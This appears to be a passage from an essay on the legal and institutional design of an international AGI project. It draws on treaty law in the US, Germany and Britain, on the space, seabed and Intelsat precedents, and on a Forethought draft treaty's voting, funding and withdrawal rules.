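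A treaty can, however, widen what Congress may do. In the 1910s two federal courts struck down laws protecting migratory birds because they thought wildlife was a matter for the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain covering birds that cross the Canadian border, and Congress passed a new law to implement it. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), reasoning that Congress may implement a valid treaty even where it might otherwise lack the power to legislate.

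This could help a Congress that wanted option Y and admitted that Americans would lose 2 units. Its lawyers would not have to argue that the loss served the "general Welfare of the United States", because Congress would be carrying out a treaty. But some judges and scholars think *Holland* was wrong, and others think it does not cover agreements made without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A Congress that needed the extra power would be safer with a treaty than with one of those agreements.

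*Reid v. Covert* (1957) limits what a treaty can authorize. Military courts had convicted two American women of murdering their servicemen husbands in England and Japan. Agreements with both countries allowed such trials, but the Supreme Court held that the women had a right to a civilian trial with a jury. Four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution. A treaty therefore could not give a machine an officer's power or let Congress hand over its legislative power without an intelligible principle.

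Congress can also override a treaty by passing a later law. According to the American Society of International Law's guide *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, the United States would then be in breach towards its treaty partners, so judges try to reconcile the law and the treaty when interpreting them.

### Germany and Britain

Article 59 of Germany's Basic Law requires a federal statute before Germany can ratify a treaty that regulates its political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation. A treaty on a worldwide AI system would do both. The statute gives the treaty the rank of ordinary federal law, so German officials could rely on any clause precise enough to apply. The Federal Constitutional Court confirmed in 2015, in a case about a tax treaty with Turkey, that a later Bundestag may pass a statute that conflicts with a treaty.

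Germany needs further authority to join a body that will exercise public power over people in Germany. Article 24 lets the Bundestag transfer such powers to international organisations by statute. Article 23 covers the European Union and requires two-thirds majorities in both chambers if a transfer changes the substance of the constitution. The constitution's core principles still apply under both articles, including those behind the Lisbon judgment's limits on transferring power.

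A European AI project might fall under Article 23 of Germany's Basic Law even if it were formally separate from the EU. In 2017 the Bundestag unanimously approved an agreement to create a European patent court, with only about 35 members present. Three years later the Constitutional Court declared the approving statute void. It held that the patent court was so closely tied to the EU that the statute needed the votes of two-thirds of all members. Parliament then passed the statute again with the required majority.

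British ministers can negotiate and sign treaties on their own authority. Since 2010 they have normally had to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can block ratification for a further 21 days by voting against it, and can do so repeatedly. If only the House of Lords objects, the minister only has to explain why the treaty should go ahead.

Ratifying a treaty does not change British law. If a treaty required equal weighting but Parliament had not passed an Act to implement it, ministers would still be bound by existing statutes. For example, an aid minister who may spend money only to reduce poverty could not use the treaty to justify spending it for another purpose.

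### What space and the seabed have yielded

States have twice promised all of humanity the benefits of a new frontier. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires them to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously, but its Foreign Relations Committee first recorded its understanding that the United States could still decide how to share the benefits of its own space activities. The UN General Assembly similarly declared in 1996 that states are free to determine all aspects of their cooperation in space.

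People everywhere have gained from space technology. The United States provides GPS signals and Landsat satellite images for free, and farmers and ships' crews use them in countries that have never launched a rocket. But it does this by choice, and could probably start charging without breaching Article I. The treaty more firmly establishes freedoms and prohibitions, such as the freedom of any state to explore space and the ban on claiming the Moon.

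States tried something more demanding for the deep seabed. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the minerals beyond national waters "the common heritage of mankind". Mining must benefit humanity as a whole, with particular regard to developing countries, and the International Seabed Authority must share the financial benefits fairly.

Under the convention, a mining applicant proposes two sites of equal estimated value, and the Authority chooses one to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise, much as one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. A country that produces oil or gas from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must pay 1 percent of the value of production in the sixth year, rising to 7 percent from the twelfth. States can therefore agree on exact figures for sharing, although 7 percent is far from equal weight.

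By 2025 the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts, but nobody had started commercial mining, so there were no royalties to share. The United States had not joined. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention, partly because it obliged mining companies to transfer technology. A 1994 agreement dropped that obligation and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined, but the Senate has never approved the convention or the agreement.

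In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American statute. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its US subsidiary within days. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state may bypass the common system. The United States maintains that it never agreed to that system and that mining is a freedom of the high seas. In January 2026 American regulators began letting companies apply to explore and to mine at the same time.

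The United States, the leading space power, accepted a promise to share that let it decide what to share, but it stayed out of the seabed treaty, which would have limited that choice. These are only two cases, and American objections to the seabed treaty went beyond sharing. But a treaty on equal weighting would require far more than the seabed treaty's 7 percent, and it would achieve little if the state with the most capable AI refused to join.

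### Intelsat

In the 1960s the United States joined and led an international project to build a new technology. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, ran the first worldwide satellite network. Its first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

American authority came from a statute, the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, in which Congress called for a system that would serve "the United States and other countries", with attention to poorer ones. The Act also required the president to keep dealings with foreign governments consistent with "the national interest and foreign policy of the United States". Congress authorised services for foreigners as part of a national policy, and it kept the right to change or repeal the Act at any time and to allow separate satellite systems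 if the national interest required them.

The Act created a private company, COMSAT, to represent the United States. The president appointed 3 of its 15 directors, and all 15 had to be American citizens. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. Selling shares avoided much of the problem of consent because shareholders, unlike taxpayers, chose to put up their money. But taxpayers had paid for the rockets and much of the early research.

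American officials had strong national motives. The United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and officials wanted a quick victory that would impress developing countries. They also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries. The satellites they preferred needed simpler ground stations, which suited both poor countries and the American military.

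The first agreement, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), dates from August 1964. In it, the members promised efficient service "for the benefit of all nations of the world". Each member had votes in proportion to its share of the costs, and the United States began with about 60 percent of them. Most matters needed only a simple majority, so COMSAT, which cast the US votes, could decide them alone, but 14 kinds of decision also needed at least 12.5 percentage points of votes from other members. In practice the members decided most things unanimously.

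America's allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) set the permanent terms, which took effect in 1973 and aimed at "the benefit of all mankind". Every state had one vote in an assembly that considered general policy. On the board that ran the system, votes still depended on investment, which was now based on how much each member used the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes from at least four governors or the support of all but three governors, so a nearly united board could outvote the largest investor.

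Intelsat offered its users equal terms, but this did not give them equal weight. Under the 1971 agreement, a ministry in Chad and an American broadcaster paid the same price for the same channel, but the broadcaster could afford hundreds of channels. Even these equal prices became a burden on rich members, because when competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its prices there, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged far more. Rich states lost interest, the end of the Cold War removed much of the American motive, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

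### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill applies this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress. His draft treaty would create an organisation to build AGI and later superintelligence "for the benefit of all humanity". The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

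Members would hire one or more companies to build the system and would stop training the most powerful models elsewhere unless they had permission. Non-member countries that accepted the same restriction and did not attack members would be in "good standing". They would get access to some of the models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

| Who holds the equity | Share |
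|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Votes would be allocated according to equity, except that companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. Major decisions include when to release a model, whether to amend the treaty, and what limits to place on the "model spec", the document that sets out the AI's goals and conduct. The draft also says that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person.

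MacAskill writes that the United States will agree to the project only if it serves American interests and appears to do so. This condition is not a term of the draft treaty, but it explains most of the design. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions while "letting the US call the shots day to day". In return, the United States would share the costs with them, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of computer chips.

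Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) defends unequal votes because one vote per country would give tiny states enormous influence per person, and one vote per person could let a country seize control after AGI by creating vast numbers of digital citizens. The paper also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies representation by a hundred million, while extending it from there to all of humanity multiplies it by less than a hundred. This is a good reason to fear a dictator more than a small coalition, but it has less force for someone in Nigeria whom neither represents.

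### Can nine founders serve eight billion people?

Trustees can serve people who did not elect them, such as the patients of a children's hospital. In principle, nine governments could likewise run an AI system for everybody.

But hospital trustees may not divide the profits among themselves, whereas MacAskill's voters would earn returns on their equity. If the project made 100 units of profit and every country was in good standing, the United States would get 52 units for its main stake. Half of the reserved 10 percent goes to countries by population and half is split equally among them, so India, with about 18 percent of the world's people, would get about 0.9 units unless it bought shares. The United States would then get more than 200 times as much per person as India.

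Americans would have paid for their stake, and profit is only part of what a system produces. A cheap malaria vaccine could do more good in India than the dividend. But representatives who answer to American voters would have good reason to prefer profitable projects over those that do the most good.

The draft's wording would not stop them, because an AI that favoured all nine founding countries over everyone else would not be loyal to any *single* country. Like Bostrom's common good principle, the phrase "for the benefit of all humanity" does not specify how much each person should count, so a small payment to everyone might satisfy it.

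The two-thirds rule could also let the United States set the limits on the AI's goals by itself, if the treaty counted only shares with votes. If companies bought all of the last 23 percent of the equity, at most 77 percent would carry votes, and the American 52 percent would be just over two-thirds of that (67.5 percent). MacAskill clearly doesn't intend to give the United States this power, because his main text also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. But he left that condition out of the draft treaty.

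The stated aim and the voting rule are therefore compatible only because the aim is vague. Equal weighting would need its own clause, and members would have to protect it from the ordinary two-thirds vote. The 1971 Intelsat agreement is a possible model. Amendments needed the approval of either two-thirds of the member states, holding two-thirds of the investment, or 85 percent of the states regardless of investment.

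A citizens' floor would also need redrafting for a group of paying states. Suppose an option left Americans 3 units ahead and Germans 2 units behind. The founders as a group would be 1 unit ahead, but that would do little to help a German minister keep an oath to increase the German people's benefit. A floor for each founding state would rule out such an option, but it would also leave the system fewer options.

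### What stays with national officials

An international organisation can employ staff who have promised not to take orders from any government, so they could give everyone's interests equal weight without a conflict of loyalty. It can also give people abroad some say in the AI's goal through their governments, which partly answers the objection that nobody asked the state funding the AI to look after them.

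Governments, however, send the people who vote on its board and tell them how to vote. Congress has long passed laws directing American representatives at the World Bank to use their "voice and vote" for or against particular kinds of loan. It could similarly order the American member of an AI board to oppose anything like option Y. With 52 percent of the votes, that member's opposition would be enough to defeat it.

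The board's decisions also would not automatically become law in member states. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its parties agree each year on exceptions to a ban on the pesticide methyl bromide. An environmental group sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for allowing more methyl bromide than the parties had agreed to. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that such later agreements were not enforceable American law, partly because Congress might otherwise have handed lawmaking to an international body. If an AI board tightened the model spec, Congress might similarly need to act before American officials had to comply.

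National officials would still have to find the money. Intelsat's members based their contributions on a total cost of $200 million, and the 1964 agreement did not require any member to contribute beyond that. Such a cap would suit the Bundestag, which may not accept open-ended liabilities. MacAskill's draft has no cap, and he expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight smaller founders' 15 percent share would be $150 billion.

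A member state can stop paying its dues without leaving the organization. Two American statutes from the 1990s forbid funding for UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, the United States immediately stopped its payments, which had made up more than a fifth of the agency's budget. The United States lost its vote there two years later.

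A separate body can make compensation harder to obtain. International organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits in national courts. In 1985 the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money while owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, and in 1989 the House of Lords ruled that the council alone was liable for its debts. Such a rule protects taxpayers, but someone injured by an international AI system might find that neither the organisation nor its members had to pay, unless the treaty provided for claims.

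### Leaving

In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave more than 60 international organisations and agreements, calling them "contrary to the interests of the United States". Nevitt and Patel (2026) note in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that one of them was the climate treaty the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. An AI treaty that left Americans 2 units worse off and helped everyone else would be an obvious candidate for withdrawal.

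The Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty. In the nineteenth century presidents and Congress usually treated the power as shared, but in the twentieth presidents increasingly acted alone. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. The legal scholar Harold Koh argues that leaving a treaty should require the same degree of approval from Congress or the Senate as joining it, but no court has adopted this rule.

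In 2023, Congress passed a law forbidding the president to leave NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an Act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind. Congress could pass a similar one for an AI treaty, but the Justice Department claimed in 2020 that the president alone controls withdrawal and that Congress may not interfere. Courts might now be more willing to decide that dispute, but finding someone with standing to sue would be the harder problem.

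A later president could probably bring the country back into a treaty. Nevitt and Patel argue that the Senate's 1992 consent to the climate treaty still stands, so a new president could rejoin it without another vote. For an AI system, this could mean that its goals change after each election.

British ministers can usually leave a treaty on their own authority. But in 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that they needed an Act of Parliament to begin leaving the European Union, because leaving would remove rights that Parliament had made part of domestic law. A detailed statute on the AI treaty might therefore make it harder for ministers to leave. In Germany, the prevailing view is that the government can end a treaty without a new statute.

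Leaving a treaty does not by itself repeal the law that implements it. If Congress had ordered equal weighting in a statute that did not depend on treaty membership, American officials would still have to obey it after the president withdrew. Congress might lose the extra power that *Missouri v. Holland* gives it, but the statute would remain valid if Congress's ordinary powers were enough to support it.

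Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice. They lost their votes immediately but normally still owed their share of contracts the organisation had already authorised. MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause. International law generally lets a state leave a treaty without one only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give a year's notice.

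A year could be a long time if the system were close to superintelligence, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Forethought's proposal therefore relies on engineering as well as law. Leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, if that proved technically possible, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. A government that broke the treaty and seized the data centres might still not get a working system.
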